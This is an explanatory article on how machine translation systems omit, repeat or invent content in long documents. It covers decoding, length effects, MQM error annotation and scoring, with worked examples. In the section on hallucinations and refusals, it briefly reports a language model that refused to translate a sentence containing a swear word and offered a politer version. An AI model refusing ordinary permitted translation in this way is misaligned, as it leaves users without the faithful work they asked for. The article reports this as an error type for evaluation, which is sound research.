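# Omissions, repetitions and invented content in machine translation of long texts

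## How translation systems handle a text longer than one sentence

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one language into another. Systems range from dedicated services such as DeepL and Google Translate to general language models such as GPT and Gemini, and many now accept a long document all at once. The translation (the target) usually reads well, but it can omit parts of the original text (the source), repeat passages or add material that was not in the source. A reader may be unable to detect these errors from the target alone.

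A made-up letter from a landlord to a tenant illustrates the problem. The German source has three paragraphs:

> Wir bestätigen den Eingang Ihrer Kündigung zum 31. März.
>
> Die Kaution behalten wir ein, bis die Heizkostenabrechnung vorliegt. Einwände richten Sie bitte bis zum 15. Februar schriftlich an uns.
>
> Bitte vereinbaren Sie mit der Hausverwaltung einen Termin für die Übergabe der Schlüssel.

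Suppose a system returns this:

> We confirm receipt of your notice to end the tenancy on 31 March.
>
> Please arrange an appointment with the property management to hand over the keys.

Both English sentences are accurate and together make a complete, polite letter, but the middle paragraph is missing. In that paragraph, the landlord withholds the deposit until the heating bill is ready and gives the tenant until 15 February to object in writing. A tenant who knows no German has no reason to look for it. Readers often notice a mistranslated word because it produces an odd phrase, but the paragraphs around a missing one still read normally. Readers can find the omission only by comparing the translation with the source, which someone who needs a 200-page contract translated usually can't do.

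### Writing the target token by token

A neural translation system works in tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "Deposit" may be a single token, while *Heizkostenabrechnung* probably takes several. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has already written. The software picks one token, appends it to the target, and the model computes again. If *x* is the source and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the tokens of the target up to step *t*, the probability of a complete translation of *T* tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

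$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which represents no text and marks the end of the output. Generation stops as soon as the software picks this token, which is the last one in the formula, *y* at step *T*. Its probability, like that of every other token, comes from patterns in the training data, in this case where translations end. The procedure does not track which source sentences have been translated.

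In the landlord's letter, the model has just written "31 March." and a paragraph break. It might now give a probability of 0.70 to "We", which would open the paragraph on the deposit, 0.25 to "Please", which would open the one on the keys, and 0.02 to the end-of-sequence token (the numbers are invented). If the software picks "Please", the model continues from a translation that has skipped the deposit, and will probably never return to it. If the software picks the end-of-sequence token, the translation ends after one paragraph, still in faultless English.

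Translation systems commonly choose their output by beam search or sampling. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step, extends them all, and returns the best finished one. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes these probabilities flatter or sharper, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. With sampling, two runs on the same document can differ in what they leave out.

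### Translation models and general language models

Systems built only for translation have mostly used an encoder-decoder design. The encoder turns the source text into vectors, one per token, and the decoder uses those vectors to generate the translation. NLLB, an open model from Meta that covers about 200 languages, uses this design.

Most general language models have only a decoder. The instruction, source and translation form one continuous sequence, and the translation is whatever the model writes after the prompt. The formula still holds, except that *x* now includes the instruction. The prompts are often short. For their competition entry, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) cast the model as a professional translator, told it to "output only the translation, with no explanations", and supplied the two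 languages and the text. They did not explicitly ask for a complete translation. They had the model translate each document eight times in sequence, asking it each time after the first to improve on the previous version. The model writes the whole text again from the first token in each round, so in principle it can restore a passage missing from the previous version or drop one that was there.

The two families have largely merged. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) regard the field as having moved almost entirely to large language models. Their paper, *North Small Translate*, describes a decoder-only model from the company Cohere, with 218 billion parameters, which they trained further for translation. They filtered the training data automatically, requiring source and target to have exactly the same number of lines and paragraphs, which would have excluded a pair like the landlord's letter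 and its shortened English version.

### Attention, positions and limits

Attention lets a model use information from the text available to it. For each new token, the model compares the current position with every available token, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens according to their weights. When the decoder writes "deposit", *Kaution* should get most of the weight. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million and one of 10,000 tokens needs about a hundred million. Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, name more efficient attention as one of two technical changes that made it feasible to translate a document in a single pass.

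The other change concerns position encodings. Attention on its own ignores word order, so developers add a signal that marks each token's position. The original Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind nearly all of these systems, encodes the absolute position, counted from the start of the text. Recent language models mostly encode the distance between tokens instead, usually by a method called RoPE. According to Peng and colleagues, relative encodings work better on texts longer than any in training, though both kinds have trouble with them. A model trained on documents of natural length also gets far less practice at high positions, because very few documents have a five-thousandth token.

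Models also have two hard limits on length. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, and in a decoder-only model the instruction, the source and the growing translation all share it. The output limit caps the number of tokens in one reply. It is usually well below the context window, so a book may fit as input while its translation is too long for one reply. Some models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which leaves less room for the translation if the provider counts those tokens towards the limit. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) set no cap on the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its output grew 6.6-fold.

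A translation that reaches the output limit tends to break off in mid-sentence, and most programming interfaces report the cause. If the model instead produces the end-of-sequence token too early, the interface reports a normal finish, which makes the missing text much harder for a checker to notice.

### Four ways to process a document

The oldest method is to translate sentence by sentence. Software splits the source, the model translates each sentence without access to the others, and the software joins the results. The inputs are short and each has its own output, so a program can detect when a sentence comes back empty, though a clause can still go missing inside a sentence. But the model lacks the context that some sentences need. If the landlord's next sentence were *Sie wird mit der letzten Miete verrechnet*, the system would need the earlier mention of the deposit to tell that *sie*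 means "it" and not "she". *DocHPLT* (2025), a collection of documents for training translation systems, lists pronouns among the things sentence-level translation typically loses, along with words left unsaid because the context supplies them, connectives between sentences, and consistent vocabulary. For example, the same *Kaution* in a contract might become a "deposit" on page 2 and a "bond" on page 9.

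Some systems give the model a few neighbouring sentences as context, usually the preceding ones, but still have it translate one sentence at a time. Researchers call this Doc2Sent. The context helps with pronouns and ambiguous words, and each input sentence still has one matching output. It helps less with consistency across a long document, because the model is given only the sentences near the one it is translating. A prompted language model may also translate some of the context, in which case those sentences appear twice in the joined document.

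A chunk is several consecutive sentences sent in one request. Within a chunk, the model can keep pronouns and terms consistent between sentences, and can merge or split sentences as a human translator would. The weak points are the boundaries between chunks, where the translation of a term may change or a pronoun may refer to something in the previous chunk. Completeness also becomes harder to check, because a correct translation of ten sentences may have only nine.

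In March 2023, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how much the extra text helps, reported in *Document-Level Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT translate Chinese web fiction into English. Among the methods they tested, one gave it a single sentence per turn in one long chat, so that the earlier sentences stayed in view, and another gave it several consecutive sentences per turn. To score consistency, they counted how often the translations matched across every pair of occurrences of a repeated term. The rate was 0.29 for single sentences and 0.33 for groups. Chinese often omits pronouns that English needs, and ChatGPT supplied the right one in 41% of cases with single sentences and 44% with groups. These are small gains on twelve texts, and even the better method translated a term the same way in only a third of the pairs. In a variant with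 a marker around each sentence, ChatGPT sometimes dropped the markers and ran the sentences together.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still have trouble with terms across a document. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026), announcing a 2026 competition on terminology, described the previous year's systems as nearly perfect on single sentences but well short of that on documents.

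In whole-document translation, or Doc2Doc, the model receives the full text and writes the full translation in one pass. It can use every earlier mention of a term, as well as later text, which can resolve an ambiguity on page 1. The risks grow with length because the model has to keep its place through the entire source and stop at the right point. Quality also tends to fall as the input grows, as Peng and colleagues measured on two systems in 2024. Source and target sentences may not match one to one, so a program cannot reliably detect omissions by counting sentences.

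Language models differ widely in how often they can translate a whole document and keep its paragraph breaks. For the main WMT competition of 2025, the organisers sent full documents to a range of models and switched to one paragraph at a time if a model failed to return the document with its paragraph breaks intact. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the data as whole documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%, Claude 4 67.5%, DeepSeek-V3 57.2% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 27.1%. The paper attributes the failures to window size or lost paragraph breaks. The remaining percentages are not omission rates, because a model can fail the check by merging two paragraphs without losing a sentence, and can pass it after dropping a sentence from the middle of a paragraph.

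### From sentences to documents

For most of the field's history, researchers built and tested translation systems on isolated sentences. Around 2017 they began to add a sentence or two of context, and over the following years some trained models on longer stretches of text. Later, the general language model GPT-4 outscored commercial translation systems when Wang and colleagues had professional evaluators rate Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 3.0, against 2.1 for Tencent's system, 1.9 for DeepL and 1.7 for Google Translate. But Tencent's system scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation.

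WMT has run competitions, called shared tasks, since 2006, and they are a fair guide to what the field considers normal. The 2025 general translation task supplied whole documents, not divided into sentences, and let entrants decide whether to split them. WMT (2025) described the literary domain, one of the task's four main domains, as the one that focuses on long context. All but one of the outside entries used generative language models, a few of them alongside an encoder-decoder. The 2026 task again supplied whole documents, and WMT (2026) added instructions to follow, such as translating the text inside a JSON or HTML file and returning a valid file. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists a conference programme that includes a multi-step agent built for document-level translation, a set of test cases for refusals and hallucinations, and an audit of how quality metrics treat omissions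 and additions.

"Document-level" can refer to texts of very different lengths. In the English part of the 2025 test set, news documents average about 640 words and speech documents about 145, or one paragraph, based on totals from Kocmi and colleagues. The longest texts are two chapters of amateur fiction of nearly 5,000 words each. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reused that test set to study human evaluation and cut the longer documents into shorter ones for that purpose. A good score on such a test is evidence of how well a system translates a news article, but weak evidence of how well it translates a 200-page contract.

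## What counts as an omission, a repetition or invented content

Two people who check the same translation for missing text can arrive at different counts. If a paragraph of four sentences is missing, one may record a single error and the other four. Huidrom and Belz (2023), who reviewed schemes for classifying errors in machine-generated text, found almost complete agreement on the broadest division, into omitted, added and replaced content, but less agreement on the finer types. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, say that trained linguists disagree about where an error starts and ends, which type it is and how serious it is. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language and don't think better training would remove it. Fixed rules narrow the disagreement and let a reader work out what a published error rate includes.

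### Error types and severities

Most translation researchers use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that came out of an EU project in 2014. An annotator highlights each group of wrong words, called an error span, and gives it a type and a severity. In 2018, W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* published definitions of more than 100 error types, only a few of which matter for completeness.

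An omission is content in the source that is missing from the target. An addition is the reverse. Both belong to the accuracy category of errors, as does untranslated text, such as a sentence left in Japanese in an English translation. Omissions are hard to mark because the target has no words to highlight. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which adapted MQM for research at Google, let annotators highlight the missing words in the source. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) instructs annotators to use a [MISSING] tag instead. Highlighting the source is better for long texts because the tag records that something is gone but not what or how much.

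In MQM, repetition is called "duplication". W3C lists it under fluency, the group for faults that a reader can find without the source, and gives the example of a paragraph that appears twice in a row. In a long contract, a reader may still need the source, because the lawyer may have deliberately used the same sentence on pages 3 and 40. A passage therefore counts as a repetition only if it occurs more often in the target than in the source. The list by Freitag and colleagues has no such type, and its nearest fit is addition.

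A hallucination is an addition or replacement detached from the meaning of the source. Lommel and colleagues classify it under mistranslation, the error type for target text that misrepresents the source. This fits an invented sentence that replaces a real one. If the invented sentence is extra, addition is the better label.

In many research papers, "under-translation" means omission and "over-translation" means addition. In the W3C definitions, an under-translation is less specific than the source and an over-translation is more specific, for example if a word for "boy" becomes one that applies only to very young boys.

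Lommel and colleagues describe four severity levels. A minor error has a limited effect on the text's usability. A major error seriously affects understanding, reliability or use. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. A neutral mark records a preference and carries no penalty. The missing paragraph in the landlord's letter is a critical omission, because a tenant who never learns of the deadline may lose money.

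### Hallucinations, refusals and commentary

The older division of hallucinations comes from research on systems built only for translation. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied single sentences from a German-to-English model and sorted the hallucinations into three kinds:

- An oscillatory hallucination repeats words or phrases. A sentence explaining the term *Aporie* became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
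- A strongly detached hallucination is fluent and keeps only a trace of the source. From a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm, the model produced a sentence about a hotel near the train station there.
- A fully detached hallucination keeps nothing. An invitation to open the windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

Professional translators found 294 hallucinations in a sample that Guerreiro and colleagues had chosen for suspicious output. Of these, 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached. The researchers did not count omissions or wrong names as hallucinations, since both are failed attempts to translate what is there. Some earlier researchers did count omissions, so a "hallucination rate" may or may not include missing text. The term "repetition loop" covers both repeated phrases, as in these examples, and the repeated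 paragraphs that can occur in a long document.

General language models needed wider categories because their output may not be a translation at all. A model trained only on pairs of source and target generally produces a translation, even if a bad one. A general language model has also learned to answer questions, summarise, explain and decline requests, and it can do any of these instead of translating. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, collected examples at the translation company Language Weaver. One output was an apology for not translating a sentence with a swear word in it, with an offer to translate a politer version. Another, for "1/3" into Japanese, was a comment that a fraction needs no translation, followed by a translation. Others opened with a phrase such as "Translation into Italian:". The subtlest cases, which they call minimally detached, add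 only a word or two. For example, the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea as the program's owner.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, go further and count every unfaithful translation as a hallucination, including empty output, refusals and text in an unexpected language. By that definition, the small model Gemma 2 2B hallucinated in 19% of translations from English into Chinese and 42% into Arabic. Guerreiro and colleagues cite rates of 0.2% to 2% from earlier work on dedicated translation systems. Both the models and the definitions differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes to the gap.

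A checker can still use the MQM types for all of this if they record failures of the whole output separately. Freitag and colleagues mark an entire segment once, as "non-translation", when it is so garbled or unrelated to the source that an annotator can't pick out individual errors. A refusal, an empty reply or a text in the wrong language is best treated the same way, because recording 400 omissions when a model refuses a chapter of 400 sentences would swamp every other result. Prefaces and comments are additions. Offering two versions of a phrase is also an error, even if both are right. The American Translators Association, or ATA (2022), calls this "indecision" when an exam candidate does it.

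### Borderline cases

Translators' exams also provide a test for doubtful cases. NAATI's *Revision of a Non-Specialised Translation* (2023), from Australia's certification body for translators, defines an unjustified omission as an "element of meaning" in the source that is missing from the translation, and an unjustified insertion as one that the translation adds. The test concerns meaning, so a translator may use more or fewer words than the source.

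A translation can merge two sentences into one if it keeps all of the meaning and adds nothing. For example, the sentences in the notice "The lift is out of order. A technician is coming on Tuesday." can be joined with "and". "The lift is out of order until a technician comes on Tuesday" contains an addition, because it implies that the lift will be repaired that day, and this is not in the source.

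A translation can condense a redundancy without omitting content. The clumsy German *monatlich 900 Euro pro Monat* expresses "monthly" twice, and "900 euros a month" is a complete translation. ATA allows translators to leave unstated what readers can easily infer. But if a contract gives the rent as *900 Euro (in Worten: neunhundert)*, dropping the amount in words is an omission, because the words guard against a mistyped figure.

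An explanatory gloss such as "a Schufa report (a German credit record)" is correct. It tells English readers what German readers already know, and ATA accepts such details if they come from context or from the situation in the source. Adding the price of the report would be an error, even if the price was right. In the North Korea example, Vasileva and Sim class the name as a hallucination, but they show the sentence without its context. If the preceding sentence names the country, the translation only spells out what "its" refers to.

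A phrase that the source repeats should occur equally often in the translation. If "Section 4 applies accordingly" occurs five times in the source, a translation that includes it four times has an omission, and one that includes it six times has a repetition.

A paragraph moved elsewhere in the text is neither an omission nor an addition, and a checker who records both counts one change as two errors. The move may still be a mistranslation. NAATI gives the example of a government that announced this week that public servants would get a pay rise. If "this week" moves to the end of the sentence, the pay rise itself happens this week. Similarly, a paragraph beginning "This does not apply to commercial tenants" can change meaning if it follows the wrong clause.

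A translation that summarizes the source contains an omission, even if it covers every point. Suppose a lease allows hamsters without permission but requires a written request before a tenant gets a dog. The translation "The rules on pets depend on the animal" covers the topic, but the tenant can't act on it. ATA also counts lost irony or emphasis as an omission, and tells candidates not to rewrite or improve the source. If only a few details are missing, the checker can mark each one. If the whole text has been reduced to a summary, marking all of it once is more honest than guessing the number of errors.

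### An annotated translation

Here is a made-up notice from a city's water supplier, with an accurate translation and a faulty one.

| | Source | Accurate translation | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Die Stadtwerke haben im Leitungswasser der Nordstadt Keime gefunden. | The municipal utility has found bacteria in the tap water in Nordstadt. | Here is the English translation: The municipal utility has found bacteria in the tap water in Nordstadt. |
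| 2 | Das Wasserwerk versorgt den Stadtteil seit 1962. | The waterworks has supplied the district since 1962. | |
| 3 | Trinken Sie das Leitungswasser bis auf Weiteres nicht. | Do not drink the tap water until further notice. | Drink the tap water until further notice. |
| 4 | Zum Duschen können Sie es weiterhin benutzen. | You can still use it for showering. | You can still use it for showering. |
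| 5 | Für Säuglinge geben wir kostenlos Trinkwasser in Flaschen aus. | We are handing out free bottled drinking water for infants. | We are handing out free bottled drinking water. |
| 6 | Die Ausgabestelle befindet sich in der Turnhalle der Grundschule. | The distribution point is in the gym of the primary school. | The distribution point is in the Turnhalle of the primary school and is open daily from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
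| 7 | Sie ist täglich von 8 bis 18 Uhr geöffnet. | It is open daily from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Please bring proof of identity. |
| 8 | Wir informieren Sie, sobald das Wasser wieder einwandfrei ist. | We will let you know as soon as the water is safe again. | We will let you know as soon as the water is safe again. |

The marks below use the default MQM penalties of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

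| Span | Type | Severity | Reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is the English translation:" | Addition | Minor | Readers will ignore it | 1 |
| Source sentence 2, all of it | Omission | Minor | Nobody needs the date to stay safe | 1 |
| "Drink" | Mistranslation | Critical | People may fall ill | 25 |
| Second "You can still use it for showering." | Repetition | Minor | Clumsy but harmless | 1 |
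| *Für Säuglinge* in source sentence 5 | Omission | Major | Adults will queue for water meant for babies | 5 |
| "Turnhalle" | Untranslated text | Minor | Readers can still find the school | 1 |
| "Please bring proof of identity." | Addition (hallucination) | Major | Parents without papers may stay away | 5 |

The total is 39 points. The system merged sentences 6 and 7 correctly, so the merger is not marked as an error. The invented sentence appears beside sentence 7 only because it comes at that point in the text. It does not replace the opening hours, which are in the merged sentence.

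"Drink" is a false instruction, so it does not belong among the omissions, even though *nicht* has no counterpart in the target. W3C classes a very similar case, a limit on a medicine dose that has lost its "not", as a mistranslation. Prieto Ramos's (2023) *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, a scheme for legal translation in international institutions, has a separate type for opposite meaning. Under either scheme, a count of omissions alone would exclude the most dangerous error in the notice.

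### How marks become a score

With all error types weighted equally, the basic MQM score as Lommel and colleagues define it is

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i}{N}\right)$$

where *s*ᵢ is the penalty for error *i* and *N* is the number of words checked, usually counted in the source. The German notice has 67 words, so its score is 100 × (1 − 39/67), or about 42. The same result is 582 penalty points per 1,000 words. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept five points per 1,000 words, and a buyer of technical help written by users 28. In many systems a single critical error means failure regardless of the score.

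*LQM* (2026), a variant for scoring sentences, uses the same penalties but divides by the length of the translation. The faulty notice has 85 words and would score 54. On long texts, repetition can raise the score under this formula. If the system had repeated the line about showering ten more times and the annotator had marked the whole loop as one minor error, the translation would be 70 words longer and its score would rise to 75. Dividing by the length of the source avoids this.

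Freitag and colleagues score each segment from 0 to 25, where 25 is worst, and average the results. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. A non-translation scores 25. They dropped the critical severity because its meaning depends on how the text is used, so "Drink" would score only 5, the same as the missing *Für Säuglinge*. They also ignore how long an error is and count no more than five errors per segment. The notice averages 2.4 when scored sentence by sentence, but gets 17 when scored as one segment, because only the five worst errors count. Long segments reach that limit quickly, and a segment with five major omissions gets the same score as one with fifty.

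The penalties are conventions and differ between schemes. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, so a critical error counts as much as 30 minor ones. It counts as much as 25 in the default MQM weights and as much as five for Prieto Ramos, although a critical error can also disqualify the text outright. Prieto Ramos penalises a repeated error only once per text so, on a strict reading, a system that dropped the same safety warning from six chapters would lose points for only one of those omissions.

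### Words, sentences and paragraphs

An omission rate depends on the unit counted and on whether partial losses are included. One of the eight source sentences in the notice is missing entirely, a rate of 12.5%. If the missing *Für Säuglinge* counts too, two of the eight sentences have lost something, and the rate is 25%. In words, the two omissions come to 9 out of 67, or 13%. If the notice is a single paragraph, no paragraph is missing and the rate is zero. All four figures are correct, so a published rate means little unless the authors say how they counted.

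None of these rates reflects how much an error matters. The penalty for omitting sentence 2, which has seven words, is one point, while the penalty for omitting the single word *nicht* is 25. Not knowing when the waterworks opened won't change what readers do, but without *nicht* the text tells them to drink the water, and they may do it. A missing sentence can be just as serious if it contains the warning, so severity has to depend on what the text is for. ATA's graders may mark a sentence missing from the middle of a passage as one omission or several, depending on how much is lost. If more than a full sentence is missing at the end, they don't grade the passage.

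Averages become less useful as documents get longer. At 250 words a page, a 200-page contract has 50,000 words. If its translation has one critical omission and no other errors, it gets 0.5 penalty points per 1,000 words and scores 99.95, well within the limit of five points for legal work. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who noticed a similar problem. One major mistranslation was enough to fail a single page, but nobody wanted to allow seven of them in seven pages. Anyone checking a long document should therefore list each critical error alongside the score.

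Spot checks have a related weakness. Lommel and colleagues point out that errors are not spread evenly through a text and recommend evaluating all of it, though they concede that nobody has the resources. A checker who reads a random 5,000 words of that contract has about a one in ten chance of reading the part where a paragraph is missing.

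## Why text goes missing as the input grows

Translation systems tend to leave out more as the input gets longer. A model may have had too little training on texts of that length, or it may produce the end-of-sequence token too early. Experiments on small models support both explanations. The software also enforces an output limit, so a translation that reaches it is cut off. In other cases, a model may start to summarise instead of translating. Researchers have seen a model do this but haven't shown why. The model's attention may jump from one sentence to a similar one further on, but this is still only a plausible guess.

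### The same talks in longer and longer chunks

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of length by repeatedly translating 52 TED talks from English into French, with chunk sizes ranging from a single sentence to about 2,048 tokens. They rejoined the chunks and scored each talk as a whole, so every comparison was between translations of the same text. They tested a small version of NLLB, with 600 million parameters, and TowerBase, with 7 billion. TowerBase's developers made it by further training Llama 2, a general language model, on translation.

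Their main score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. On its own, this measure would favour a system that translated only the easy parts. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, a factor that lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

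Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. Peng and colleagues print this penalty in brackets beside each score. For NLLB with 512-token chunks, on the talks from the 2014 test set, it is 0.44. The natural logarithm of 0.44 is −0.82, so *r*/*c* is 1.82, and the output was about 55% as long as the human translation. The conversion is approximate because one figure covers 15 talks.

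| Chunk size (tokens) | NLLB: BLEU | NLLB: penalty | NLLB: length against reference | TowerBase: BLEU | TowerBase: penalty | TowerBase: length against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 45.1 | 0.97 | 97% | 43.4 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 256 | 33.9 | 0.82 | 83% | 44.0 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 512 | 14.6 | 0.44 | 55% | 42.9 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 768 | 7.3 | 0.27 | 43% | 39.6 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1,024 | 8.8 | 0.56 | 63% | 38.5 | 0.98 | 98% |
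| 1,200 | | | | 37.4 | 0.92 | 92% |
| 1,600 | | | | 33.3 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 2,048 | | | | 24.0 | 0.97 | 97% |

NLLB omitted text as soon as it had to translate several sentences at once. At 1,024 tokens, its output grew longer again, but BLEU hardly rose, so most of the extra text must have been wrong or repeated.

Word counts are an unreliable check for completeness, because repeated text can make up for missing text. TowerBase's BLEU score fell from 43.4 to 24.0 while the length of its output stayed close to that of the reference, and the researchers found more repetition as the chunks grew. They also matched the output against all 5,103 sentences in their four test sets. With 2,048-token chunks, 151 sentences had no translation from TowerBase, about 3%. When it translated single sentences, none were missing. NLLB did worst at 768 tokens, where 1,618 sentences had no translation, nearly a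 third. These counts are probably too low, because the matching software can assign a repeated passage to a sentence that the model skipped.

Peng and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare each talk's score at one chunk size with its score at the next, because a few unusual talks could distort an average. NLLB's score fell by an average of 9.2 BLEU points between single sentences and 256 tokens, and by another 19.1 between 256 and 512. TowerBase's score did not change significantly up to 768 tokens, but then fell by 3.4 points by 1,024, 4.7 between 1,200 and 1,600, and 5.9 between 1,600 and 2,048.

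Translation quality fell most near the end of long chunks. The researchers picked 794 sentences from the final parts of long talks. In a small chunk, such a sentence comes soon after the start, but in a large one it may come more than a thousand tokens in. They scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that rates a translated sentence against its source and reference, and multiplied the scores by 100. When the average position moved from token 779 to token 1,477, TowerBase's score for the same sentences dropped by 26.3 points. All earlier moves together had lowered it by less than 10. Someone with time to check only part of a long translation should therefore read the end of each chunk first.

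### Too little practice with long texts

Peng and colleagues also tested whether training explains the decline. They trained both models further (fine-tuned them) on other TED talks, cut into pieces of up to 1,024 tokens. In one version of this training data, most pieces were fairly short, averaging 341 tokens. In the other, long pieces were about as common as short ones, and the average was 504. Both versions used the same talks, so they differed mainly in how much of the text came in long pieces.

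The share of long pieces in the training data mattered a great deal for NLLB. On 1,024-token chunks of the 2014 talks, the model trained with more long pieces reached a BLEU of 42.6, close to its score on single sentences. The other model scored 28.6, and its output was only about 74% as long as the reference. On 256-token chunks, the two had similar BLEU scores. Both declined beyond 1,024 tokens, at lengths neither had trained on. At 2,048 tokens, the better model scored 27.4, and its output was about 73% as long as the reference. This is good evidence that a model of this kind drops text because the input is longer than what it trained on. The results for TowerBase are less clear. Fine-tuning improved its scores at every length, but the choice between the two versions of the data made no significant difference, and its scores still fell sharply at 2,048 tokens.

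One possible reason is that models get too little training on high position numbers. Peng and colleagues tried to correct this by shifting the numbering, so that a short text might start at position 1,400 instead of 1. For NLLB trained mostly on short texts, this added 7.8 BLEU points at 1,024 tokens and 7.3 at 2,048. When NLLB had already been trained on long texts, shifting made no significant difference at 1,024 tokens and added only 3.3 points at 2,048. For TowerBase, it made no significant difference at any length. TowerBase uses RoPE, so its result is more relevant to recent models.

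Even where the shift raised BLEU, the translations were still incomplete. With 2,048-token chunks, the number of sentences without a translation rose from 801 to 1,089 for the NLLB version trained mostly on short pieces. The shifted models also repeated themselves less, so the matching software may have had less surplus text to pair with untranslated sentences.

The idea that training length limits output length predates these models. *Attention Focusing for Neural Machine Translation by Bridging Source and Target Embeddings* (2017) reported that quality fell on long sentences. It suggested that this was probably because the systems tended to stop early and because their training had excluded sentences of more than 50 words. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) tested the second explanation on a simple text-editing task and on translation. They found that output length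 followed the lengths in the training data more closely than the length of the input.

If that is right, a model trained only on long texts should do badly on short ones. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing the Length Bias Problem in Document-Level Neural Machine Translation*, trained models on pieces close to 512 tokens and found that translation quality dropped on much shorter inputs as well as on longer ones. When they varied the length of the training pieces, a model's BLEU on European Parliament debates rose from 31.2 to 32.1. The gain is modest, but the drop on short inputs shows that length can't be the whole problem.

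Researchers still treat this mismatch as a problem in models of about 7 billion parameters. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B translate TED talks both whole and in chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. From English into six other languages, BLEU was 25.9 for whole talks and 30.0 for chunks. From those languages into English, the scores were nearly equal, at 35.5 for whole talks and 35.4 for chunks. A model may therefore handle a given length in one direction but not in the other. The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on whole documents, so the results don't show whether chunking would have helped those larger models. Training on whole documents doesn't always solve the problem either. In *DocHPLT*, models trained that way did worse than models trained on chunks of ten sentences, and the researchers suspect this was because document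 lengths varied widely.

### Stopping early

A model with plenty of practice at long lengths can still stop too soon. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*, trace this to the way beam search ranks finished translations. Because the probability of a translation is a product of many numbers below one, software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each token then adds a negative number, and every extra sentence lowers the total. To keep short translations from always winning, the software usually divides by the length:

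$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

With α set to 1, a common choice, the score is the average log-probability per token. A sentence that is harder to predict than the rest lowers this average, so the software can get a better score by leaving it out. Even a simple sentence is hard to predict when its words have many acceptable translations.

Suppose beam search ranks translations by their average log-probability per token. The first 100 tokens of a translation average −0.5, and the last sentence has 20 tokens that average −1. The complete translation scores −70/120, or −0.58, ignoring the small penalty for the final end-of-sequence token. If that token has a probability of only 0.02 after the first 100 tokens, its log-probability is −3.9, and a translation that stops there scores −53.9/100, or −0.54. Beam search therefore returns the shorter version, even though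 the model assigned a 98% probability to continuing. If the last sentence had been as predictable as the rest, the complete translation would have scored −0.50, and beam search would have returned it.

Only a very low probability for the end-of-sequence token can prevent the omission. In this example, it would have to be below about 1 in 4,000 for the complete translation to score higher than the incomplete one. If the missing part were 40 tokens long and equally hard, it would have to be below one in a million. Shao and colleagues measured this probability and found that it falls when text is missing, and falls further when more is missing, but not fast enough to make up for what the software gains by skipping a long passage.

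To count omissions without human readers, researchers invented a language with three words, A, B and C. A usually translates as A, while C has a 40% chance of translating as C and a 30% chance each of becoming A or B. The most probable translation of any text is therefore a copy of it. They trained a small model on a million such texts and tested it on 1,000 more, each with one to five sentences. The model left out a sentence in 27 cases and added one in 2. It dropped the last sentence 17 times and the second-to-last 4 times, and merged the last two 6 times. C made up 44% of the omitted sentences, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

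Errors in the training texts would not alone explain why the output had 27 omissions and only 2 additions. Each training sentence had a 15% chance of being dropped or doubled, to imitate the noise in real data, so the model could have learned to omit sentences from its examples. But dropping and doubling were equally common in training. The ranking rule is a good explanation for the imbalance in the output.

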